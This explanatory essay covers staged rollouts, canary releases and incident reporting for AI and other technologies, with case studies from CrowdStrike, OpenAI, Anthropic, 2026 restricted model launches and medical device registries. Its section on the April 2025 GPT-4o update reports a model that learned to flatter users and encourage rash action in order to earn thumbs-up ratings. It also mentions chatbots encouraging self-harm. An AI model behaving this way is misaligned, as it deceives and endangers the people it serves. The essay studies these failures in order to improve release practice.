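Replaying past conversations exposes no users to the new model, but the conversations come from people who were exposed to an earlier model's risks. Replaying GPT-5 conversations could have helped OpenAI catch calculator hacking before it reached GPT-5.1 users, but the replay could not have protected GPT-5 users from GPT-5's faults.

Replaying past conversations causes no new failures for users, and discarding them would leave later users exposed to faults that the developer could have found. The method still poses a privacy risk. OpenAI reduces this risk by removing identifying details, using only data that users have allowed it to use, and publishing only totals. WildChat's contributors gave more specific permission, since they agreed to publication.

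The defence is weaker if a company releases a model early to collect conversations, because its first users would then take a risk partly for the benefit of later ones. A company with no earlier product faces this choice most directly, because it has no conversations of its own to replay. It could start with WildChat or invited testers, but if the model has an ability that no earlier system had, there are no real conversations involving that ability until somebody uses it.

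## Staged rollout

A staged rollout can show how people respond to a new model, which a replay can't, because the first users receive the model's answers. Failures in the first stage therefore affect real people. The method can limit that harm but not prevent it, and only if the developer notices a failure before releasing the model more widely.

### How a canary release works

Software engineers call the first stage a canary release, after the birds that coal miners carried underground to detect poisonous gas. An airline with a new chatbot could run one like this:

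1. Pick 1% of customers at random as the canary group and give them the new chatbot.
2. Pick another 1% at random as the control group, who keep the old one.
3. Choose in advance what to measure, such as how many customers complain or ask for a human.
4. Set a waiting time, perhaps a week, before anyone may raise the share.
5. Set a stopping threshold, such as a complaint rate a fifth above the control group's.
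6. Roll back if the new chatbot crosses the threshold. Otherwise raise the share to 5%, then 25%, then 100%, with the same checks each time.

The control group helps separate the new chatbot's effects from those of other events during the trial. If a snowstorm closes Toronto's airport, complaints will rise in both groups, whereas in a comparison with the previous week, the chatbot would wrongly appear to be the cause. Netflix's engineers use a freshly started copy of the old software as the control, because a server that has been running for weeks can behave differently from one that has just started.

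The groups also have to be large enough. Suppose 2% of customers complain about the old chatbot and 2.4% about the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the airline needs about 21,000 customers in each group. If the new chatbot crashed in every conversation, a few customers would be enough.

Tracking more measures lets the airline catch more kinds of failure, but it also produces more false alarms. If the airline tracked 20 unrelated measures and gave each a 5% chance of a false alarm, a good chatbot would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

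Each stage must last longer than harm takes to come to light, so one week is too short if refund disputes usually take a month to reach the airline's staff. Rollback does not repay a customer who has already bought the wrong ticket or restore files that an agent has deleted. As the earlier calculation of harm before a rollback showed, starting small prevents little harm when detection depends on a fixed number of rare reports.

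### Similar practices with other purposes

Canary releases and A/B tests both split users at random, but a canary release checks whether the new version has broken anything, while an A/B test measures which version users prefer or use more. One experiment can do both if the developer measures both outcomes, but a version can win an A/B test and still fail in ways that users miss or even enjoy.

A beta programme offers an unfinished version to volunteers, who expect faults and often describe them in detail. This makes it useful for discovering new kinds of failure, but a poor way to estimate how often they occur, because volunteers tend to use the product differently from everyone else.

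With trusted access, the developer first releases the system to customers it thinks are unlikely to misuse it. Several developers released their strongest models this way in 2026.

A developer can also publish in stages a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but it cannot recall them once people have downloaded copies. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019 because it was concerned that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Each stage gave the public a stronger model, whereas a staged rollout gives the same model to more people. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but this was only indirect evidence about the full model, which OpenAI could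 not have recalled if it had turned out to be harmful. The delay also gave OpenAI limited control, since two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full-size model in August.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its program that watches computers for signs of an attack. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

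Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on Falcon, so new versions did not reach everyone at once. The faulty update was a small file of patterns for recognising new attacks, which the company described as configuration data, not code. Such files went to all customers immediately, whatever version they had chosen.

According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, the file contained a pattern with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first value, it read memory it should not have accessed. Falcon runs in the most privileged part of Windows, so its failure crashed the whole machine.

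CrowdStrike's automatic checker passed the July file because it was built on the wrong assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. A stress test in March and several earlier files of the same kind had gone well because their last field accepted anything, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. CrowdStrike relied on those successes and did not run the July file in Falcon before sending it out.

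The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed again on restarting, before they could download the repair. Staff often had to delete the file by hand, one computer at a time.

A canary group of 1,000 machines would almost certainly have exposed the fault within minutes. Customers waiting for new patterns are open to the newest attacks, but a wait of even ten minutes would have been enough here. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, starting with a canary group, and lets customers decide when to receive them. It also corrected the checker, made Falcon count the values before reading them, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

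This was about the easiest kind of failure for a canary release to catch, because the crashes were immediate and obvious, and the fault affected nearly every machine that could receive it. AI failures are often harder to detect because they are slower to appear, less obvious and less widespread.

### A flattering update that users liked

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to GPT-4o on a small number of users before releasing it widely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an A/B test that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI released the update because of the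 users' positive response.

After the release, it became clear that, as well as flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The A/B test was especially poor at detecting sycophancy because it used the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards that shaped the update, and it believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test then counted thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to earn them through flattery would pass. A larger test would have increased confidence in the result without fixing this problem.

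The rollout had no direct measure of sycophancy. A developer could use a grading model to read random conversations from the canary and control groups and count the replies that agree with a false claim or encourage a rash plan. OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and that problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

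The waiting time was probably too short as well. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys being told that a business idea is brilliant may rate the reply highly straight away and regret the advice only months later.

OpenAI also carried out the full release quickly, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce it. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so holding the update at 1% over the weekend would have spared most of them. It is less certain that OpenAI would have recognised the problem at 1%. Five million people can produce a lot of complaints, but somebody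 at the company would have had to give them more weight than the favourable ratings.

OpenAI also plans to add an "alpha" phase to some releases, in which volunteers comment on a model before launch. In written comments, volunteers can describe unease that a thumbs-up wouldn't show. But OpenAI says one of its main lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and those people may not sign up to test software.

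### A fault that grew from 0.8% to 16%

A failure can also start small and spread after the developer has stopped looking for it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a case from 2025. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would accept much longer inputs, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, which accidentally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

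At first, the error affected a share of requests about the size of a typical canary group. But nobody had chosen that group, so nobody was comparing it with a control group, and the error barely changed the overall figures. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 5% of normal replies and 15% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises from 5% to 5.08%, and Anthropic would need about 580,000 rated replies for an 80% chance of detecting the change. With 16% misrouted, the rate rises to 6.6%, and about 1,600 rated replies would be enough. If Anthropic had instead compared replies by the servers that produced them, about 50 ratings from the wrong servers would have been enough from the first day.

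The percentages also understate how many people the fault affected. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Once a request went to a wrong server, the user's later messages in that conversation tended to go there too, so some people got one poor answer after another while most saw nothing unusual.

Two more faults appeared in late August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. Anthropic has since added a simple test for unexpected characters to its release process.

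The other came from an attempt to improve how the models choose each word. Engineers removed a workaround from the previous December because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. That fault sometimes eliminated the most likely next word, but only for certain models and when the chips processed certain numbers of requests together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Testers would have had to compare the new code with an exact calculation under many different loads to find the fault reliably, but a canary group gets only the loads that happen to arise.

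Anthropic was already using canary groups, benchmarks and spot checks. Its tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users complained in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation. Later, the complaints seemed to contradict one another because three faults were affecting different models and platforms. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

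When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the server change made that day. Engineers corrected the routing on 4 September, 30 days after the error began, though the fix took longer to reach every platform. Anthropic now intends to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. That seems the right remedy for this kind of fault, because a test at release can't detect harm that depends on a later change.

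### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a similar problem with changes to Claude Code and related products. InfoQ, a software news site, reported six weeks of complaints in *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

| Change | In force | What was missing |
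|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | A measure of whether users would accept worse answers for faster ones |
| Old reasoning deleted from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | A wait long enough for people to leave a session and return, using the public version |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | A broad comparison of the same model with and without the instruction |

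Anthropic made the first change, lowering Claude Code's default effort to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it appeared to have frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort made answers slightly worse but much faster on most tasks. Users disagreed about the tradeoff. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to see, but most people left it on medium, so in practice the company had chosen for them. It restored the higher default after more complaints.

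The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. Instead it deleted the reasoning at every later turn, so the model kept working but lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Many of them were running different builds from the public one, and an unrelated change to the display hid the bug in most of the sessions where engineers might have seen it.

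A canary group could have revealed this bug without anyone judging the quality of the code. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing work stored from earlier requests, and Anthropic thinks this is why some customers hit their usage limits sooner than expected. This reuse is easy to measure automatically. If the company had compared it between the canary group and other users for a few days, including sessions that people had left and resumed, the difference would probably have been clear.

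For the third change, Anthropic told the model to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and used a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The instruction had gone out on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so users of that model couldn't tell whether the model or the instruction had caused what they saw. A control group with the new model and the old instructions would have separated their effects.

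InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, analysed 6,852 of her session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match the causes Anthropic found. The number of files an agent reads before it edits one is a useful measure and is easy to compare between a canary group and a control group.

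Anthropic has promised waiting periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for any change that could trade off against intelligence. But engineers might not have applied this rule to the deletion of old reasoning, because nobody expected it to make the model less capable. CrowdStrike treated its file as mere data, OpenAI expected a "fairly subtle update", and Anthropic's server change in 2025 was routine. All four changes got too little scrutiny because somebody had judged in advance that they were minor. A safer rule would be to stage every change unless there is an urgent reason not to.

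A company making many changes would have many canary releases running at once, but this need not confuse the results if the company assigns users to each change independently and at random. Users with the new instruction would then be just as likely as everyone else to have the lower reasoning effort, so comparing users with and without the instruction would isolate its average effect. In Anthropic's case, the changes reached different users on different schedules, and their combined effect looked like a vague general decline.

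### The restricted launches of 2026

Several of 2026's most capable models went first to a few chosen organisations. In April OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for security work, to applicants it had vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In July Google offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published neither its criteria for choosing these users nor a date for general release.

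OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that, at the US government's request, only a small group of partners would have access at first. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, put the number at about 20, each approved by the government. CAISI did further testing in the meantime, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. General access began on 9 July (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here*, 2026).

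Google's Gemini 4 Argon also took 13 days to reach ordinary subscribers. On 30 September, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was limiting access. The first outside users were trusted security specialists in Google's Fairwind Program, though thousands of Google employees were already using the model (Kanchwala, 2026, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*). Google opened it to paying subscribers and developers on 13 October (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*).

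These launches were mainly meant to limit misuse. A model that is good at finding security holes can help people patch or exploit them, and giving it to defenders first lets them start patching before attackers have the same tool. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes checks to ensure that members use the models only for defence and research. Giving defenders a head start can be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing about how its model fails.

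Both companies also said they wanted to learn. OpenAI hoped to find out whether GPT-5.6's safeguards would stop misuse and whether they would interfere with legitimate work. Trusted partners are well placed to answer the second question, since they do legitimate work and will complain if the model refuses to help. They are much less useful for answering the first, because OpenAI chose them partly for being unlikely to attempt misuse. Evidence about misuse had to come from red-team exercises, which continued during the preview.

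The preview also excluded ChatGPT. Partners could use GPT-5.6 only through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the company's service for software developers, so a tendency like GPT-4o's to flatter people who wanted personal advice could easily have gone unnoticed.

Kanchwala reports that Google would use feedback from Argon's first users to refine the model's safeguards, but also that trusted defenders would get the model without its safeguards against cyber misuse. Those defenders could not report how often the missing safeguards wrongly block a request. Their feedback could still improve other protections, such as those against instructions hidden in web pages.

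The companies have published very little evidence of what they learned. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a procedure for reproducing and fixing reported attacks, but neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published how many failures its early users found, how many legitimate requests the safeguards blocked or what changed before general release. The reported results are mostly about what the models can do. Wiz, a security company, used Argon to find a serious flaw in healthcare software that Google says earlier leading models had missed. Google DeepMind (2026) quoted early testers of Flash Cyber on how capable it was. The day before GPT-5.6's general release, Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) noted that many of the most enthusiastic reviews came from OpenAI's own employees and that independent review was limited.

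Even with full reporting, 20 partners and 13 days would support only modest conclusions. If none of 20 organisations ran into a particular problem, the share of similar organisations that would run into it could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper bound). The partners may have sent millions of requests, enough to measure common faults in their own work quite precisely. But requests from the same company resemble one another, so a million requests from 20 companies provide less information than a million from unrelated users. And 13 days is shorter than the 24 days that Anthropic's routing error went almost unnoticed before it grew.

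OpenAI said it did not want this kind of government process to become the normal way to release models, because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and many defenders. Restricting access is easier to justify as a brief precaution against misuse than as a way to learn about failures, at least until the companies publish what they learned.

### Early users and later users

The restricted launches face an old objection to staged releases, which is that early users are unlike later ones. If the airline first offered its chatbot to frequent flyers, the chatbot would get many questions about upgrades and few about bereavement fares. Frequent flyers also know the airline's rules and might spot a wrong answer that would mislead someone else, so the chatbot could serve them well and still fail the customers who need it most.

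Random assignment answers much of this objection. A random 1% of all customers will include roughly the same share of bereaved people, people who write poor English and first-time users of the website as the full customer base. Because only chance decides who gets the new chatbot, any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the chatbot. Feedback from invited customers can't establish this, however much of it is collected.

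Randomly assigning each message to the old or new version could give a customer both in the same conversation, and would prevent any gradual effect from building up. Assigning each customer to one version avoids both problems, but the canary group's requests also have to run on the same range of hardware as everyone else's. Otherwise, the developer could miss a fault that appears only on certain chips. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on chips from three companies.

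Random assignment samples only people who already use the product. If the new chatbot can issue refunds, it may attract fraudsters who had no reason to contact the old one. But they may stay away while only 1% of customers can reach it, because a trick that works for one reader in a hundred is hardly worth posting online. The canary group would then show very little fraud, and the true rate would appear only after the full release.

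Developers can combine restricted access with random assignment. A developer worried about misuse could start with trusted organisations, then move to a random 1% of ordinary users and wait again before expanding access further. The second stage takes more time, but it includes people whom the first stage deliberately left out.

Some failures depend on the size of the release. Suppose the new chatbot tells every stranded passenger to rebook on the same evening flight. If 1% of passengers follow the advice, they all get seats, and the canary group does better than the control group. If everyone follows it, the flight fills up and most passengers are left at the airport. The airline can discover this only in the later stages, so it has to keep a control group and keep checking until the rollout is nearly complete.

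## Incident databases and medical device registries

A new version can still fail after a staged rollout has reached everyone, and learning from those failures depends on somebody recording what went wrong. Medical device regulators and aviation authorities have kept such records for decades, and how they collect reports largely determines what they can learn.

### Four kinds of record

A press-based collection gathers failures that journalists, courts or researchers have already made public. Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada is in the AI Incident Database because a tribunal published its decision and newspapers covered it. A voluntary confidential system takes reports from people involved, such as pilots, and conceals who they are. Mandatory reporting laws require manufacturers or operators to report certain failures. A registry records every use of a device, whether or not it fails.

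| Kind of record | Example | Who supplies it | Includes a count of uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press-based collection | AI Incident Database | Journalists, then volunteers or software | No |
| Voluntary confidential reports | NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Pilots, controllers and crew | No |
| Mandatory reports | Device makers' reports to the US regulator | Manufacturers and hospitals | Usually not |
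| Registry | National hip registries | Hospitals, after every operation | Yes |

### Why reports cannot give a failure rate

The number of reports depends on how often people use a system as well as on how often it fails:

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures reported

Suppose an airline's chatbot handles a million refund conversations a year. After the first year, the airline improves the chatbot and halves its failure rate. In the second year, a newspaper covers one customer's case, and other customers realise they can complain.

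| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share reported | 1% | 10% |
| Reports | 10 | 50 |

Suppose publicity makes each failure ten times as likely to be reported, while the number of failures halves. Reports would rise fivefold, from 10 to 50. If use had also tripled, there would be 150. Knowing the number of conversations would correct for the growth in use but not for the publicity. A registry avoids both problems because it counts every use and checks the outcome whether or not anyone complains.

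Something similar may have happened with chatbots and suicide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, entries about chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. But the researchers estimated that these conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. On those figures, the share with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%.

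The estimate is rough because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that the problem was getting worse. They assigned most of the remaining probability to no clear trend. Even if harm per conversation did fall, 1.6 million more conversations went badly than the year before, so the total is still a concern.

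### The AI collections

Volunteers supply most of the reports in the AI Incident Database. By the time of Mengesha's study, it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most sent in an article they had read about a failure. Editors then decide whether each submission describes a new incident. The database then held 1,460 incidents, and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

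The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents and hazards in news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

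The monitor is larger partly because it counts some events more than once. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit filed months after a death can create a second entry. It also includes general articles about trends. For the question about chatbots and self-harm, the monitor produced 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed the trend stories and duplicates, three individual cases remained.

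The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's reports by cause, type of harm and severity. This makes the reports easier to search, but because the tracker collects no incidents of its own, it can't independently confirm trends found in the database.

What all three contain depends on what the press covers and what the people searching it look for. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 concerned Kosovo. Atherton, the lead editor, had noticed reports of faked election videos there and searched back through the local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

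Large English-speaking companies get too much attention, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared incidents with companies' financial filings. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a single event to report. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that reporters are losing interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and that this now outweighs the effect of greater public attention on coverage.

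Press reports can also be wrong about what happened. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents checked 253 reported incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, and in two cases the source contradicted the story. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

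### Whether the databases prevent repeats

No published study appears to have measured whether the AI Incident Database stops companies from repeating one another's mistakes. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) compared developers' concerns with 874 incidents from the database. The comparison can show whether those concerns match the recorded incidents, but not whether reading about an incident changes what developers build.

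The most practical attempt so far comes from Trustible, a company that sponsors the database. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible's software helps a company find past incidents relevant to a planned system. A language model writes a short statement of each failed system's purpose, and the software compares it with the purpose of the new one. A company planning a coding assistant could then find an incident in which another firm's tool produced unlicensed code. Matching by purpose seems better than matching by vendor, since one general model can appear in hundreds of unrelated incidents. But the article reports no failures that the method has prevented.

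McGregor (2026), the database's founder, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that he expected companies and governments to share their own incident data, but that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. He blames liability, because a company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand it to that person's lawyers. He therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. That could make each company's own products safer, but other companies would have to discover the same failures for themselves.

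### MAUDE and its missing reports

Medical device manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again, normally within 30 days. Hospitals also have reporting duties, and patients and doctors can report voluntarily. The FDA therefore doesn't have to rely on the press to learn about device failures. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and the agency receives more than two million a year.

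Even so, the FDA warns that nobody can use these reports alone to calculate a failure rate or compare devices. The reports may be incomplete or mistaken, many failures go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often doctors use each device. In 1986 the GAO found that less than 1% of hospitals' device problems reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. This shows how little a voluntary system can catch, but it doesn't tell us the present rate, because Congress made reporting mandatory for hospitals in 1990.

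Reports can also reach the regulator without reaching the public. For years the FDA let some manufacturers send summaries of well-known problems to a separate, non-public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the non-public one. A surgeon who checked MAUDE could not have seen the scale of the problem there. The FDA ended the programme and published the old reports in 2019.

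A rise in reports about an AI device can be hard to interpret. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, and its maker added AI in 2021. According to a 2026 Reuters investigation, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterwards. The increase is a reason to investigate, but the reports were unconfirmed, and without the number of operations before and after, nobody can tell how much of it came from the AI. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. One patient allegedly had a stroke during surgery with TruDi in May 2023, and the AI Incident Database added an entry for it three years later.

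### The ASR hip

The best evidence for registries comes from the ASR, an artificial hip that failed. DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, began selling it outside the United States in 2003. Both surfaces of the joint were metal, which DePuy hoped would wear more slowly than plastic. One version capped the patient's own thigh bone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint.

The FDA cleared the XL in 2005 through the 510(k) route, which requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. DePuy did not have to run a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over five decades. Some of these were metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because they failed too often. A long series of small changes had produced a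 new design that nobody had tested in patients.

Australia's national registry records nearly every hip replacement in the country and any later revision, an operation to repair or replace the implant. In 2007 it reported that the version of DePuy's ASR implant that caps the bone needed revision more often than expected. DePuy attributed many early failures to how surgeons had positioned the implant, much as the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had blamed submarine crews for the Mark 14 torpedo's failures. DePuy stopped selling the ASR in Australia in December 2009, citing poor sales.

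De Steiger and colleagues (2011) later published the registry's five-year results. Surgeons had revised 9.3% of ASR XL hips, compared with 3.4% of other conventional hip replacements. The figures for the capping version were 10.9% and 4.0%. The registry for England and Wales found higher rates, about 12–13% for the two versions. DePuy recalled both worldwide in August 2010, by which time about 93,000 people had received one.

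The United States had no national hip registry at the time. The New York Times reported in March 2010 that the FDA had received about 300 complaints about the ASR over roughly two years. Surgeons implanted the ASR in about 37,000 Americans in all, so counting complaints as failures would have given a failure rate of less than 1%, about a tenth of what the Australian registry found.

But the registry's warning did not stop the sales. The registry could only publish its figures, not withdraw an implant, so three years passed between the first Australian report and the worldwide recall.

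### Latency of harm and phased introduction

Part of the delay was unavoidable. The ASR's surfaces shed tiny metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue, but a bad hip implant could look normal in the first months, and patients usually didn't need another operation for years.

More patients would not have made the harm appear sooner, because failures took time to show. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between revision rates of 9.3% and 3.4%, researchers would need to follow about 270 patients with each kind of hip for five years. DePuy sold more than 300 times that many ASR hips. Sales averaged about 13,000 a year, so if a typical failure took three years to show, about 40,000 people would have received the implant before the earliest patients' problems became clear.

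Phased introduction tries to keep the number of patients small during this wait. The Swedish surgeon Henrik Malchau proposed a version in 1995:

1. Test the implant's strength and wear in the laboratory.
2. Put it into a few dozen patients and measure early signs of failure.
3. Compare it with an established implant in several hundred patients at different hospitals.
4. Release it generally, and follow every patient through a registry.

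The second step shortens the wait by looking for a sign that appears before the harm. Surgeons place tiny metal beads in the bone around the implant, and pairs of X-rays show whether the implant has moved by a fraction of a millimetre. Movement over the first two years can predict loosening much later. *RSA and registries* (Nelissen et al., 2011) found that knee replacements tested this way needed 22–35% fewer revisions in national registries than untested ones. The comparison was not randomised, and manufacturers that pay for the test may also design better knees. The method could have missed the ASR's main fault because metal particles can damage tissue around an implant that hasn't moved.

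After the ASR recall, Britain set up a voluntary scheme called Beyond Compliance, in which independent experts advise a manufacturer on how quickly to release a new implant and monitor its results in the national registry. A slower release makes patients wait longer for implants that turn out to be better. For hips, the delay seems to do little harm, since established designs already work well for most people.

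An AI developer faces a harder version of the same problem. If emotional dependence on a chatbot takes two years to cause visible harm, the company will probably have replaced the model several times by then. It could follow the same users across versions but would struggle to tell which version caused the harm. It could also look for an early sign, such as growing use late at night or fewer conversations about friends. Like the movement of an implant, such a sign would be useful only if researchers had shown that it predicts later harm.

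### Recalls of AI devices

AI medical devices have mostly reached American patients through the same 510(k) route as the ASR. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

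Most of the recalled devices had no published clinical validation. This fits the view that companies discover problems in use that a trial could have found earlier, but it doesn't prove it, because companies that run trials may differ in other ways. Early recalls can also be a good sign, because software makers can spot a wrong measurement quickly and correct it without an operation, whereas DePuy's recall left patients with the implant still inside them. A recall count has the same weakness as a report count, since a device that nobody monitors may never be recalled. The figure of 60 out of 950 also understates the share that will eventually be recalled, because many of the devices had only recently gone on sale.

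### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

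The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

NASA removes identifying details from a report before anyone else sees it, and the FAA may not use the report to punish the person who filed it. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot with another recent violation may not qualify.

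When reports identify a hazard, such as a misleading chart or a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer, but can't order a correction. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but nobody can say how many accidents the reports prevented, because aircraft, warning systems and training also improved.

Kumar and colleagues note that, according to NASA itself, the reports also cannot be used to estimate the total frequency of near misses or a stable trend. The protection from penalties adds a bias, because pilots have the most reason to report mistakes that a controller has probably noticed. These limits matter little for the system's purpose, because one clear account of a confusing approach to Dulles would have been enough to warn TWA.

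AI has no equivalent. An engineer who sees an agent nearly delete a customer's files has no neutral body to report it to, and no promise of protection for the company or the engineer. McGregor wants the same blameless culture in AI, and suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where they already have working channels for sharing weaknesses. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define the kinds of AI incident and start with voluntary reporting.

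### What the law requires AI companies to report

AI companies already have some legal duties to report, but these cover only the gravest failures.

| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, for frontier models | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Without undue delay |
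| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, 15 otherwise |
| New York's RAISE Act, for frontier models | January 2027 | 72 hours |

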